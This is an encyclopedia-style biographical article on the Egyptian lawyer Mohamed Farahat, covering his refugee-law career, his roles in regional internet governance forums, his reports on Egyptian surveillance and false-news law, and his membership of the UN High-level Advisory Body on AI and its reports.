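# Mohamed Farahat: Egyptian lawyer in internet governance and the UN AI Advisory Body

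## From refugee law to internet governance forums

Mohamed Farahat (محمد فرحات) is an Egyptian lawyer who works on internet policy, human rights online and the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). His best-known role was a seat on the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group that the UN Secretary-General formed in October 2023. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* lists him as a legal consultant and as vice-chairman of the committee that plans the North African Internet Governance Forum. He came to this field from refugee law. Until about 2020 he worked mainly at an Egyptian foundation that gives refugees legal aid, and his first work on internet issues also concerned refugees.

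Internet governance is the making of rules, standards and policies for the internet by governments, companies, engineers and civil society. A UN working group wrote the usual definition during the World Summit on the Information Society, a two-part UN conference of 2003 and 2005. PRIDA's *Manual for the Development of National and Regional IGFs in Africa* (2019), the handbook of a joint African Union and European Union project, repeats this definition, under which governments, business and civil society, each in its own role, develop and apply "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes". Because the definition does not limit internet governance to states, a lawyer from a refugee foundation could take part.

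The same working group found that no existing body dealt with global public policy for the internet, and it recommended creating a forum to discuss it. The Secretary-General announced the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) in July 2006. The IGF is an open annual meeting that cannot make binding decisions. Participants share experience, and governments and companies may use or ignore the resulting documents. Regions and countries have since set up their own IGFs, and PRIDA counted more than 100 in 2019.

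Four of these forums matter for Farahat: the global, African, Arab and North African. Each has a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), a committee that plans the forum's programme and whose members come from government, business, civil society, and the technical and academic communities. The four MAGs are separate, and a seat on one does not normally bring a seat on another.

Digital rights are human rights as they apply online. Farahat wrote the Egyptian chapter of *Digital Rights in Closing Civic Space*, a volume in which Roberts (2021) counts privacy and freedom of opinion among these rights. According to Roberts, governments breach digital rights when they spy on people's communications, restrict their connections or arrest them for expressing political opinions online. Civic space means the places, offline or online, where citizens can speak, meet and organise freely.

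### Training and legal practice

Almost everything on record about Farahat's education and early career comes from short biographies that he or his hosts supplied. Sessionize's *Mohamed Farahat*, a speaker profile on a conference website, carries a notice that speakers provide the data and that the site is not responsible for their accuracy. It appears to be the most recent of the biographies, because it describes his UN membership in the past tense. The others overlap heavily, and at least one host published old text years after it had stopped being true, so dates matter more than usual here.

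Farahat earned his law degree at Cairo University. His biographies list four postgraduate diplomas by about 2019, in international law, human rights and civil society, international negotiation, and African studies. A fifth, in parliamentary studies, appears by February 2021. His Sessionize profile lists two more, one in interdisciplinary philosophical studies and one in migration and refugee studies from the American University in Cairo. Most of the others are from Cairo University, including international law from the Faculty of Law and negotiation from the Faculty of Economics and Political Science.

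Several biographies also call him a master's student. Bread&Net's *محمد فرحات* (2022), the programme entry for his November talk on legal exemptions in data protection law, lists him as working on two master's degrees at once, one in African studies and one in migration. Sessionize's later biography lists a diploma in each field but no master's degree, so it is safer not to credit him with one.

According to Sessionize, Farahat can appear before Egypt's courts of appeal and its administrative judiciary, which hears disputes with state bodies. The latter is relevant to a refugee lawyer because the state is the opposing party in residence and deportation cases. None of the biographies names a case he argued.

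Before 2014 Farahat was a legal researcher at the International Commission of Jurists, an organisation of judges and lawyers that defends the rule of law, and led the "access to justice" team at the Egyptian office of Africa and Middle East Refugee Assistance (AMERA-Egypt), a refugee aid organisation. No source dates either post. In 2014 he moved to the Egyptian Foundation for Refugee Rights (EFRR). Digital Arabia Network's *Mohamed Farahat*, the earliest biography with usable dates, records that he started there in the same kind of role, then coordinated a legal aid project that EFRR ran with the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and became programmes director in March 2015. He therefore worked with UNHCR in these years as an employee of a partner organisation, not as a member of the agency's staff.

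Around this job he built up a consultancy practice. The fullest list of clients is in a profile on Sched, a site that hosted the programme of the African IGF in 2025:

- For the International Organization for Migration (IOM) he worked on ethical recruitment of migrant workers, and on how trafficking, smuggling and labour migration policies bear on one another.
- For UNICEF, the UN children's agency, he was a consultant on justice for children.
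- CARE International in Egypt engaged him on cases of sexual and gender-based violence and on training, and Catholic Relief Services on the right to work.
- He was a legal expert for the Center for Migration and Refugee Studies at the American University in Cairo, and a researcher in a University of York project on asylum law in the Middle East and Asia.

Sessionize also lists UN Women and UNESCO. Few dates are available for this work, but his work for IOM had begun by about 2019, when Digital Arabia Network listed it as his main occupation. *Mohamed Farahat*, an undated profile on the site of GRFDT, a migration research forum, mentions IOM as recent work and still describes him as EFRR's programmes director, which suggests he did both for a time.

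No source records his departure from EFRR, but a date in 2020 or early 2021 best fits the evidence. The contributor note in Roberts, from February 2021, lists four current roles, none of them at EFRR, and the UN's biography omits EFRR. Sched still has him working there in 2025, but it also lists as current other posts he had given up, and it looks like an old biography that nobody revised.

The accounts also differ on a smaller point, which is where he worked as an analyst. Roberts describes him as a legal analyst for HUMENA for Human Rights and Civic Engagement, an advocacy organisation. According to Sched, he did this work in collaboration with Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression programme. In the UN's biography, he is an analyst with the Columbia programme itself, and "Human Rights and Civic Engagement" describes his work there instead of forming part of HUMENA's name. The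 older version, in which he worked for HUMENA, is probably the accurate one.

### How refugee work led to internet policy

Farahat's biographies do not explain why he turned to the internet, but they show that he kept his focus on refugees. His Digital Arabia Network biography, from about 2019, credits him with articles on refugees and workshops on refugees' digital rights, and does not yet mention surveillance law or AI. In November 2017 he joined African Civil Society on the Information Society (ACSIS), a network of campaign groups, and became its coordinator for Egypt. By 2019 he also belonged to the non-commercial users' group at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, and sat on the steering committee of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, which promotes human rights online.

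Farahat's work in refugee law and internet governance connected most clearly in 2020, when he was a fellow at the Collaboration on International ICT Policy for East and Southern Africa (CIPESA), a digital policy organisation. According to his CIPESA profile, he studied whether Egypt's technology-based responses to Covid-19 included refugees and what part judges play in internet freedom in North Africa.

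The first produced an article, *Promoting Digital Inclusion for Refugees Amid the Covid-19 Crisis in Egypt*, whose latest figures are from April 2021. At the end of 2020 Egypt had at least 259,292 registered refugees and asylum-seekers from 57 countries. Farahat argues that many lost their jobs in the pandemic, and with them the money for phones and data, just as the services they depended on went online. UNHCR's Egyptian office closed to visitors and used video calls even for interviews with refugees. Schools switched to distance teaching at a time when more than half of the refugees registered with UNHCR were of school age. A family without an internet connection could therefore be cut off from both its asylum application and its children's schooling. Farahat reports that connection problems stalled most of UNHCR's remote work.

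He adds that the law makes it hard for refugees without official papers to get a SIM card, even if they can afford one. He proposes that the government let them register for phone and internet service with their UNHCR identity cards. He also asks for affordable access in general, and for devices so that refugee pupils can attend lessons and sit examinations.

The article is a short piece of advocacy that relies mostly on other people's evidence, with figures from UNHCR and the World Health Organization. Two of the most striking are that refugees are 50% less likely than other people to own an internet-capable phone and that 20% of those in rural areas have no permanent means of communication, but neither is specific to Egypt. Farahat writes that refugees' internet use fell dramatically in the pandemic but gives no measurement, and he reports no interviews or survey of his own. The article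 makes a good case that exclusion was likely and shows how it would work, but it doesn't establish how many people in Egypt were affected.

The SIM card proposal is the strongest part of the article because it identifies a particular rule and an easy way to change it. Roberts notes that governments in 50 African countries made SIM registration compulsory after citizens in Tunisia and Egypt used text messages to organise politically in 2011. Registration helps the state identify callers, but it also shuts out people whose papers the state does not accept, a conflict the article does not discuss. Someone who represents refugees encounters the exclusion first, but it is closely connected to the state's ability to identify callers, which Farahat took up in his reports on Egyptian surveillance law.

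The outcome of the fellowship's other half, on judges and internet freedom, is unclear, and no publication on it has been found.

His memberships broadened over the same period. By November 2022 he belonged to the African Digital Rights Network, the group of researchers and activists behind the Roberts volume, and sat on the board of the Middle East and North Africa hub of Innovation for Change, a civil society network. Sessionize still lists both roles in the present tense, but describes him as a board member of the African Digital Rights Network. He was no longer on the steering committee of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition, a role that Bread&Net and Sessionize both list in the past tense, though Sessionize calls the body an Alliance. According to Sched, he also worked in his older field as a steering committee member and North Africa coordinator of a regional network on statelessness.

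### Roles in the forums

Farahat's first appearances were at the global IGF. His Digital Arabia Network biography lists him as a speaker and workshop organiser at the 2017 meeting in Switzerland and the 2018 meeting in France. It is the only source for this and does not give the session titles. He also attended the African IGF in Sharm el-Sheikh in December 2017, and organised a workshop at the 2019 Digital Rights and Inclusion Forum, which is not part of the IGF. Speaking at an IGF is a modest credential, because the meetings are open and organisations of every size propose sessions.

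Farahat's committee work began in his own region, on the MAG of the North African IGF. Digital Arabia Network reports his selection as recent news, which puts it in about 2019. Some later biographies call the committee a "Management Advisory Group", but they mean the same body. The forum prepares people from the region to take part in the African and global forums, so that North African concerns are heard there. It was still very new at the time. In Tunisia in 2012, its founders agreed to create it, and they adopted a charter in Marrakech in 2016. PRIDA lists only two meetings before 2019, in Egypt and Tunisia.

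The committee's members had planned a 2020 meeting in Nouakchott, the capital of Mauritania, but because of the pandemic they moved it online and postponed it to February 2021, according to the North African IGF's own report, *Fourth North African Internet Governance Forum (NAIGF) 2020*. They ran a three-day school on internet governance for 93 participants, followed by a one-day forum with two main themes, data protection and "fake news".

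Farahat was one of four speakers on the second theme. He argued that the law needs clear criteria to separate false news from the expression of an opinion, and that governments should not stretch the concept of national security to cover both. Another speaker described a new Algerian law that made it a crime to spread false news harmful to public order or state security. Half of the speakers belonged to the MAG, which had organised the panel. The report lists the Moroccan journalist Houssine Saf as a member, and the contributor note in Roberts from the same month lists Farahat as one.

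He was vice-chairman by November 2022, when Bread&Net listed him with that title, and he still held the position when the UN published its list of Advisory Body members. Sched describes both the membership and the vice-chairmanship as current, but this report follows Sessionize, a later text that describes both as past.

His seat on the African IGF's MAG is better supported than most of his roles because a newspaper reported it. New Vision's *Africa IGF MAG gets new leadership* lists him among ten members whom a nominations committee chose for the 2025–2027 term from 146 nominations in 39 countries. Well before then, the UN's biography had credited him with a role in "advisory and steering committees" of the African forum, but his 2022 Bread&Net biography doesn't mention one. He may have held an earlier position that the other biographies omit, but it seems more likely that the UN's wording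 conflates several forums.

Under the rules PRIDA sets out, this committee has 17 seats: ten for members whom the nominations committee elects, five for the conveners of the sub-regional forums, one for the African Union Commission and one for another African intergovernmental body. New Vision also describes a group of 17. The North African forum's seat went to its coordinator, Ahmed Farag, so Farahat, despite his years as vice-chairman, had to win one of the ten elected seats. Members serve for two years without pay and in a personal capacity. They divide the work among committees for the programme, fellowships and sponsorship, publicity, and the exhibition.

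A member's influence therefore lies in selection. He can press for a theme, help choose proposals and speakers, and have a say in who receives travel funding, which can determine who attends a continental forum. He does not control other parts of the event. Only governments or their institutions may bid to host it, and the secretariat at the African Union Commission seeks the funding and appoints the people who write the report. The forum makes no binding decisions, so a member who gets refugees' access to SIM cards onto the agenda secures only a discussion. That discussion may not reach many governments or businesses. PRIDA, whose manual the African forum's own secretary wrote, concedes that few of them take part, and that some African states doubt whether this way of handling internet policy works at all.

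Farahat has not served on the global forum's MAG in recent years. The UN Secretary-General appoints this committee, which advises on the programme of the forum's annual meeting and has 40 members in 2026. Farahat's name is not in the Internet Governance Forum's *MAG 2019 Members* or the lists for 2020 through 2026, and none of his biographies mentions a seat in any year. In 2025 the Egyptian member was Hossam Elgamal, from the private sector.

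The Arab IGF is the least certain of the four. According to the Arab IGF, the League of Arab States and the UN's regional commission for Western Asia lead it through a bureau whose tasks include setting up an advisory group. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #24 Open Forum on Digital Cooperation in the Arab Region* names Charles Sha'ban of the International Trademark Association as the group's chairman. There seems to be no public list of the other members, so Farahat's membership can't be confirmed or ruled out, though he has never claimed it in a biography. His only known role in the Arab IGF was speaking on a 2025 panel about AI.

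## Reports on surveillance and online speech in Egypt

The SIM card rules that Farahat criticised on behalf of refugees are a small part of the Egyptian state's powers over communication. In four texts published between February and October 2021, he examined those powers as a whole. He argues that Egypt's constitution protects private communication and free speech, but that ordinary statutes remove most of that protection.

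His Egypt chapter in Roberts examines how political change since 2000 has affected civic space and digital rights. *Coronavirus Trials in Egypt* (Farahat, 2021), a March article for the digital rights group SMEX, examines how the law separates false news from free expression. Farahat's *Egypt Digital Rights and Inclusion* reviews 2020 for Londa, the Paradigm Initiative's yearly series of country reports on digital rights in Africa. The longest text, *Surveillance Law in Africa* (Roberts, Mohamed Ali and colleagues, 2021), compares six countries using the same 12 questions, which Farahat answered for Egypt and Sudan. Londa spells his first name Mohamad and SMEX spells it Mohammed, but the texts share arguments and wording, and the surveillance report cites both the chapter and the SMEX article as his.

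All four rely mainly on statutes, court rulings and other organisations' reports. Because of the pandemic and a limited budget, the surveillance team did only desk research, between April and August 2021. Only the SMEX article contains interviews, with two lawyers. One of them, Mostafa Fouad, was deputy director of HUMENA, where Farahat was a legal analyst at about the same time.

### How civic space closed

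The February chapter begins with the political background. Under Hosni Mubarak, between 2000 and 2010, activists could criticise the government and found organisations, though a 2002 law required official approval for each new one. The 2011 uprising brought a short period of greater political freedom. After the army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the state froze the assets of human rights groups and banned some of their leaders from travelling. A 2014 change to the Penal Code allowed up to 25 years in prison for taking foreign money for activities the government considered harmful to national security.

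Farahat claims that people then took their politics online as a last resort, and that the government pursued them. Egypt had 49 million internet users by the end of 2019, up from 450,000 in 2000.

Farahat's best evidence is website blocking, which the law authorized only after it was already in practice. The authorities sharply increased blocking in May 2017 and blocked nearly 500 sites, at a time when, according to reports he cites, no Egyptian statute authorized it. In 2018, parliament passed the Cybercrime Law, which allowed blocking on grounds of national security, and the Press and Media Regulation Law, which allowed it for false news.

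### The legal argument

The surveillance report starts from Article 57 of the 2014 constitution, which makes letters, calls and electronic messages inviolable. The state may monitor them only under a reasoned judicial order, for a limited period and in cases specified by law. Egypt also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects privacy, in 1982, and Article 151 of the constitution gives ratified human rights treaties the force of law.

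Farahat then compares five statutes with this rule. The table follows his reading of them in Roberts and colleagues.

| Law | What it allows | Limits he identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Law (1958) | The president may order surveillance of all messages and all means of expression | Needs a declared emergency, which governments have often extended |
| Telecommunications Regulation Law (2003) | Users need security agencies' permission to encrypt; a state authority may take control of communication services | None |
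| Anti-Terrorism Law (2015) | Prosecutors or "any other investigating authority" may record messages, conversations and events in private places | A reasoned order for 30 days, renewable any number of times |
| Cybercrime Law (2018) | Providers must keep user data for 180 days, and investigators may order access | People may challenge an order in court, but investigators need no court's approval to issue it |
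| Personal Data Protection Law (2020) | Data held by national security bodies falls outside the law | None |

In the Cybercrime Law, "national security" covers whatever concerns the country's independence, stability or safety, as well as anything connected with the affairs of the presidency, the defence ministry, the intelligence service and the Administrative Oversight Authority. Much ordinary political criticism would fit this definition. It gives a judge few grounds to refuse a request to monitor or block, so the officials who want to do so also decide, in effect, what the term covers.

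The argument is strongest where it relies on Article 57, which binds the Egyptian state. Farahat gives more space to the International Principles, a text on communications surveillance that civil society groups drafted and more than 600 organisations signed. The text binds no state, so falling short of it is a fair criticism of a law but doesn't make surveillance illegal, although Farahat writes at one point that it does.

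Farahat also assumes that the "judicial" order required by Article 57 must come from a court, and he doesn't address an obvious objection. Article 189 of the same constitution makes the Public Prosecution part of the judiciary. If a prosecutor's order is enough, the Anti-Terrorism Law may comply. Farahat's reading is probably better, since a prosecutor who is building a case is a poor check on his own request, but he needed to argue for it.

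His treatment of the data protection law in the Londa report goes too far in concluding that security bodies possess all personal data. The law exempts these bodies from its duties, but the exemption does not by itself give them the power to collect data, and Article 57 still applies to them.

### A false-news case

According to Farahat's SMEX article, the authorities arrested Atef Hasballah el-Sayed, editor-in-chief of al-Qarar al-Dawli, in 2020 after he commented on Facebook about the growing number of Covid-19 infections. The Supreme State Security Prosecution ordered his detention for 15 days, alleging that he had spread false news and was a member of a terrorist group. Farahat also discusses Khaled Hilmi Ghoneim, a presenter whom the authorities arrested in State Security case 558 of 2020 after he shared a post about a hospital neglecting Covid patients.

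The Penal Code punishes anyone who intentionally spreads false news that would disturb public security, cause terror or harm the public interest. It doesn't define false news, but the Court of Cassation, Egypt's highest court of ordinary appeal, has partly clarified the term. In a ruling that Farahat quotes in the Londa report, the court held that the news must be false, and that the publisher must know this and publish it on purpose. It also held that a verdict is defective unless it explains both the falsehood and the publisher's knowledge of it.

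Under this test, the case against Hasballah looks hard to prove. A prosecutor would have to show that the comment was wrong and that Hasballah knew it was wrong, and an official count can't settle whether that same count is too low. But the test applies to verdicts, and Hasballah was detained before there was one. Hassan al-Azhari, the other lawyer Farahat interviewed, said that in these cases the authorities never addressed what the false news was supposed to be.

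The Economist's *Inconvenient truths* reports that the authorities arrested the journalist Mohamed Monir in June 2020 after he attacked the government's handling of the pandemic. The charges were again false news and joining a terrorist group, along with misuse of social media. He caught Covid-19 in prison while awaiting trial and died the next month.

TIMEP's *Misinfo, Disinfo, and Fake News in Egypt's COVID-19 “Infodemic”* (2020) describes both social and traditional media as full of misleading claims about the virus. According to AFTE, an Egyptian free-expression group, the prime minister told the authorities to take legal measures against anyone who spread false news or rumours about it. This order would be easier to defend if officials had identified the falsehoods. Reporters Without Borders' *Egypt blocks online “fake news” about coronavirus* found that the media regulator had announced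 blocks or limits on about a dozen news sites and social media accounts, without consistently naming them or specifying what they had got wrong.

Farahat writes that the state treated the pandemic as a national security issue, which is true of the prosecutions but too broad a description of the whole response. Hamzawy and Brown (2020), in *How Much Will the Pandemic Change Egyptian Governance and for How Long?*, found that civilian and expert bodies led the response, and that the government tolerated some debate within limits that officials policed.

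Farahat has better support for his view that criticism of policy deserves protection. In two 1995 rulings, the Supreme Constitutional Court held that free expression exists to preserve a plurality of opinions and that every citizen may criticise public action. The rulings interpret an earlier constitution, but Farahat finds the same protection in Articles 65 and 72 of the current one.

### Egypt and Sudan compared with four other countries

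*State surveillance of citizens going unchecked across Africa* (2021), the Institute of Development Studies' press release for the surveillance volume, names Egypt and Sudan as the countries where citizens' privacy had the least protection. It gives three reasons: weak law, a civil society too weak to hold the state to account, and growing state investment in surveillance technology. The finding is the work of all five authors, who rated each country's law on nine points, including whether a competent judge approves surveillance, whether the target learns of it afterwards, and whether an independent body oversees it.

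Farahat wrote the reports on the two countries that came out worst, while Grace Mutung'u wrote those on Kenya and South Africa, and Ridwan Oloyede wrote those on Nigeria and Senegal. Some of the difference between countries could therefore come from differences in how the authors rated laws, and there is no mention in the method section of a second person rating the same laws.

Court rulings also show the contrast with South Africa, independently of anyone's rating. South Africa's Constitutional Court found the main surveillance law deficient and suspended parts of it until parliament added safeguards. The closest Egyptian case Farahat found was a citizen's attempt to stop the interior ministry from buying software to monitor social media. In 2017, the administrative court dismissed the case for procedural errors and noted that the contract was already in force.

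Egypt's rating was based partly on the state of emergency in place since 2017, which, according to a note to the team's chart, removed even the partial protections in Egyptian law. On 25 October 2021, four days after the press release, President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi announced that he would not renew it. The other four statutes did not depend on the state of emergency.

### Law and practice

A study of statutes can't measure how often officials use the powers it describes, and no Egyptian law requires the government to publish the number of surveillance orders. Farahat accepts that without such figures nobody can verify whether surveillance is necessary or proportionate.

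Farahat's own history shows that Egypt had a fairly open internet and, later, a heavily blocked one under the same emergency powers. Emergency law was already in force under Mubarak, and from 2008 internet cafés took customers' names and contact details, but the February chapter reports no evidence of internet filtering before 2011. This is hard to reconcile with the surveillance report's view, taken from an earlier study, that the Emergency Law is the root of all human rights abuses in Egypt.

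Farahat relies on others' reports for evidence of what happens in practice. The most telling example comes from an AFTE report he quotes, according to which the website of Orange Egypt, a mobile operator, reserved the right to disclose customers' data on a decision by a judicial authority or by any national security agency. By accepting either, the company drops the distinction between them on which Article 57 depends. He also cites a US government report that police stopped young people in public and searched their phones for signs of political activity.

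Later reporting is consistent with this picture but is also second-hand. The New Arab's *'Status quo exposed'* (2025) reports that Ahmed Tantawi, who tried to run for president against el-Sisi, alleged that someone had repeatedly hacked his iPhone with the commercial spyware Predator.

Farahat briefly lists the government's reasons for surveillance as national security, emergencies, terrorism and cybercrime, then moves on to the statutes. He says almost nothing about the threats themselves, although the February chapter mentions insurgents in North Sinai, where the authorities cut off the internet. He examines the loss of privacy but not the benefit of surveillance, and a test of proportionality weighs the two against each other.

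This omission weakens his claims about proportionality more than his claims about how the laws are drafted. Even a grave threat doesn't explain why an order should be renewable without limit, or why national security should include everything to do with "stability". Tony Roberts, the volume's editor, concedes in the press release that states need surveillance powers to prevent terrorist atrocities, but asks them to target those powers narrowly at the most serious crimes.

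### Recommendations and what parliament did next

Farahat wants a court to approve surveillance in advance, and security bodies to obtain a reasoned court decision before they receive personal data. He asks parliament to amend or cancel the 180-day storage rule, clearly define false news and set up a committee to investigate surveillance. His proposal to let a person "who will be under surveillance" appeal against the order would not work as written, because it would warn suspects in advance. Under the principles the team used, people should be notified afterwards, at the earliest appropriate time.

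In three of the four texts, he also recommends strategic litigation (test cases brought to change the law). The most encouraging precedent he cites is a Constitutional Court ruling that struck down the Emergency Law's power to search and arrest people outside the normal rules, but did not strike down the power to monitor messages.

Most of the other proposals need parliament to act, and the February chapter had already described parliament as following the government's line. Its later record supports that description. In January 2025 it approved changes to the code of criminal procedure, which governs ordinary investigations and was not among the five laws Farahat listed. Tabikha (2025), in *Egypt's parliament approves sweeping changes to criminal procedure law*, reported that prosecutors with a court order could monitor online communications in cases involving crimes punishable by more than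 three months in prison. Some accounts omitted the court order requirement. According to Zawia3's *Egyptians Fear Privacy Invasion as New Law Permits Digital Surveillance*, parliament rejected a proposal from members to limit monitoring to two 30-day periods.

El-Sisi sent the bill back in September 2025 with objections about the inviolability of the home, the rights of the accused and alternatives to pretrial detention. According to the Library of Congress's *Egypt* (2025), he ratified the amended text on 12 November as Law 174 of 2025.

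For state security cases, the final text goes further than the January reports suggested. In the English translation, Andersen's *Law No. 174 of 2025* (2026), Article 117 lets chief prosecutors and their superiors order monitoring on their own authority when they investigate certain felonies. Zawia3 lists crimes against state security, bribery and embezzlement among them. The order can cover calls, email, private messages and the non-public parts of social media accounts. It must give reasons and lasts 30 days, but prosecutors can renew it repeatedly, and the monitoring only has to be "useful in revealing the truth". The Anti-Terrorism Law uses a similar model, which Article 117 extends to corruption. An accusation of belonging to a terrorist group, like the one against Hasballah, would probably be enough for prosecutors to order monitoring of a Facebook user.

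In its analysis of the draft, *Egypt*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 objected that such powers belong to judges. Officials mostly defended the code on other grounds. The justice ministry and parliament called it a "second constitution", and Ahram Online's *Criminal Procedures Law approved* reports ministers' claims that it guarantees fair trials and shortens pretrial detention. The New Arab reports that parliament defended the surveillance as necessary for national security.

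The new criminal procedure code is not yet in force, and the old code still applies. Law 160 of 2026 postponed the new code from 1 October 2026 to 1 October 2027, according to *لماذا تم إرجاء تطبيق قانون الإجراءات الجنائية الجديد إلى 2027؟* (على, 2026). Parliament's legislative committee wanted time to prepare staff and electronic systems and to test the systems, according to *لماذا أُرجئ تطبيق قانون الإجراءات الجنائية الجديد إلى أكتوبر 2027؟* (على, 2026).

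Farahat wrote in 2021 that the data protection law's executive regulations would reveal its real aim, and doubted that they would improve its reputation. According to Recording Law, a website on recording rules, the government issued the regulations in November 2025, and they include licences for surveillance cameras. Regulations can't override the statute they implement, so only parliament can end the law's exemption for national security bodies.

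## Membership of the UN Advisory Body on AI

Farahat's United Nations biography as a member of the Advisory Body includes his reports on Egyptian law among his credentials. It cites the surveillance volume and the Londa report but mentions no work on AI.

Secretary-General António Guterres announced the Advisory Body in New York on 26 October 2023, three years after a UN plan for digital cooperation had proposed such a group. He gave it 12 months to study and recommend ways for countries to govern AI together. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, reported that the group would have little power, but that its advice could shape a future UN agency for AI. Neither the group nor the Secretary-General could bind states or companies, so the group's proposals needed the agreement of governments.

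A senior UN official told reporters that the office of the Secretary-General's envoy on technology had selected the members, with input from UNESCO and other UN organisations. The envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, was also a member. The UN reports over 2,000 nominations, while slides from UNCTAD, its trade and development body, give a figure of more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries. Both figures can be right if some people were nominated more than once. No source shows who nominated Farahat or why the envoy's office chose him.

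The group included executives of companies that any new rules would affect. When reporters asked about conflicts of interest, the official replied that impartiality would come "organically" from bringing different interests together. Members served in a personal capacity, so Farahat did not represent Egypt or the North African IGF.

### Farahat and the other members

The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) names 39 people from 33 countries. It lists Farahat as a legal consultant and vice-chairman of the North African IGF's MAG. Only he and the digital anthropologist Rahaf Harfoush are listed without an employer or an organisation they founded.

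Many of the other members held senior posts in companies or governments. James Manyika was a senior vice president at Google's parent company, Mira Murati was chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Natasha Crampton ran Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Omar Al Olama had been the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI since 2017. Carme Artigas, who chaired the group with Manyika, was Spain's secretary of state for AI when it began. The academics included Wendy Hall, who had co-chaired the British government's AI review, and Virginia Dignum, who had a doctorate in AI and had served on the European Union's expert group on AI.

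Other members also had legal backgrounds, and some of them had worked directly on AI. Estela Aranha of Brazil had served on a commission of jurists that advised the Brazilian Senate on regulating AI. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, had a doctorate in AI and law and had advised her government on AI strategy. Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and works on privacy and online speech, was probably the most similar to Farahat. Farahat's most distinctive experience was with refugees who couldn't get a SIM card and with broadly worded security laws. This experience is relevant to AI policy, but it didn't make him an AI specialist.

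Six members were from African countries: Farahat, Manyika (Zimbabwe), Abeba Birhane (Ethiopia), Seydina Moussa Ndiaye (Senegal), Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem (South Africa) and Philip Thigo (Kenya). Three members were from Arab states: Farahat, Al Olama and Al-Abdulkarim. Farahat was the only member in both groups and the only North African.

Africa had 15% of the body's seats, although its countries make up 28% of the UN's membership. The 15% figure slightly overstates African representation, because Manyika worked for Google, and Birhane worked for the Mozilla Foundation and held a university post in Dublin.

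### The interim and final reports

The Advisory Body first met on 27 October 2023 and published its interim report on 21 December. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, remarked on how quickly it had produced the thirty-page document. The interim report set out seven functions that international governance of AI would have to perform, but did not choose an institution. The contents list in the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) gives the sixth function as monitoring risks, reporting incidents and coordinating emergency responses, and the seventh as compliance and accountability based on agreed norms.

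For developing countries, the most important function was international collaboration on data, computing capacity and talent. The UN (2023) presented this as a way to reach the Sustainable Development Goals, its members' targets for 2030, and said the report also called for an equitable voice for all countries. The three resources depend on one another. A university with trained researchers but no access to powerful chips can't train a large model, and a model trained on little Arabic or Wolof will probably work badly for speakers of those languages.

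The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out on 19 September 2024, nearly three weeks after its original deadline. By then the group had held more than 40 consultations and received over 250 written submissions, according to UNCTAD's slides.

Its best-known finding concerns the countries left out of AI governance initiatives. According to the report, governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of guides and principles on AI, but none is truly global. To show this, the group counted the countries party to each of seven prominent non-UN initiatives.

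| Initiatives joined, out of seven | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| All seven | 7 |
| Three to six | 24 |
| One or two | 44 |
| None | 118 |

The 118 countries that joined none of the initiatives are mainly in the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The number that joined all seven is less informative, because one of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and no other country could have joined it. The count also covers only formal participation, and a country can sign a declaration without having had any say in its wording. But the choice of initiatives does not easily explain why 118 countries joined none, and the UN drew the political conclusion that a few companies in a few countries could impose AI's effects on people who had no say.

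The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* made three proposals on capacity, data and computing power:

- A capacity development network would link training centres affiliated with the UN. They would teach public officials about AI governance and give researchers access to expertise, computing power and training data.
- A global fund would collect money and equipment from public and private donors. Among other things, it would pay for shared computing for developers in countries that can't afford their own.
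- A global framework for AI data would set common principles on where training data comes from and how developers use it, and would promote cultural and linguistic diversity.

The fund was meant to guarantee a minimum level of access, not to make countries equal. It would rely on contributions, so the governments and companies that already had the computing power would largely decide how much to share.

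Other recommendations dealt with institutions. ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance* lists an international scientific panel, a global dialogue on AI governance at the UN and a "Standards Exchange" to make technical standards compatible. Henshall had reported that the group might recommend a new international agency, but it instead recommended lighter arrangements that would complement existing bodies.

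### What Farahat himself said

None of these proposals can be credited to Farahat, because there is no public record of what he drafted, supported or opposed. His biographies list him only as a member. The final report represents a majority consensus, and no member had to endorse every point.

His best-documented appearance on the subject was at the Arab IGF in 2025, on a panel about AI legislation and ethics. The programme from ESCWA, the UN's regional commission for Western Asia, lists him first of eight speakers and identifies him with the Advisory Body, although its 12-month term had already ended. The other speakers included Morocco's minister for digital transition, a UNESCO official and a commissioner from Jordan's telecommunications regulator.

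The panel was to compare two ways of regulating AI and discuss what they meant for the Arab region. According to the programme, the United States and Britain take a vertical approach, in which each existing regulator deals with AI in its own sector. A horizontal approach applies one set of rules across sectors. The programme gives China and Canada as examples, although Canada's bill had lapsed in January 2025 without becoming law. Regulation should also be necessary, proportionate and transparent, according to the programme. Farahat had applied much the same tests to Egyptian surveillance law. But the organisers wrote the programme, and no transcript or report of his remarks seems to be available. There also seems to be no interview or speech, in English or Arabic, in which he discusses AI and developing countries.

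Two texts come closer to his own views. The first is an undated workshop description for the African IGF, on his Sessionize profile. It warns that citizens, businesses and governments are gradually losing control of their data, and with it their ability to innovate and to make and enforce laws online. This is similar to the Advisory Body's concern about who controls AI, but the description does not mention AI, and he may not have written it alone.

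Farahat certainly wrote the second, *Towards responsible use of artificial intelligence in science and research* (2026), a short country study for the International Science Council. In it, he asks for rules on AI governance, data protection and ethics so that misuse does not harm Egyptian research. He also lists the government's plans for building large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These include investing in infrastructure, preparing datasets for priority sectors and adapting models to Arabic.

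The Advisory Body described these same shortages, but Farahat treats them as problems for Egypt's government to solve. He doesn't mention the Advisory Body or the proposed global fund. The study is about one country, so it can't show what he thinks the rest of the world owes to countries with less computing power.

### What came of the recommendations

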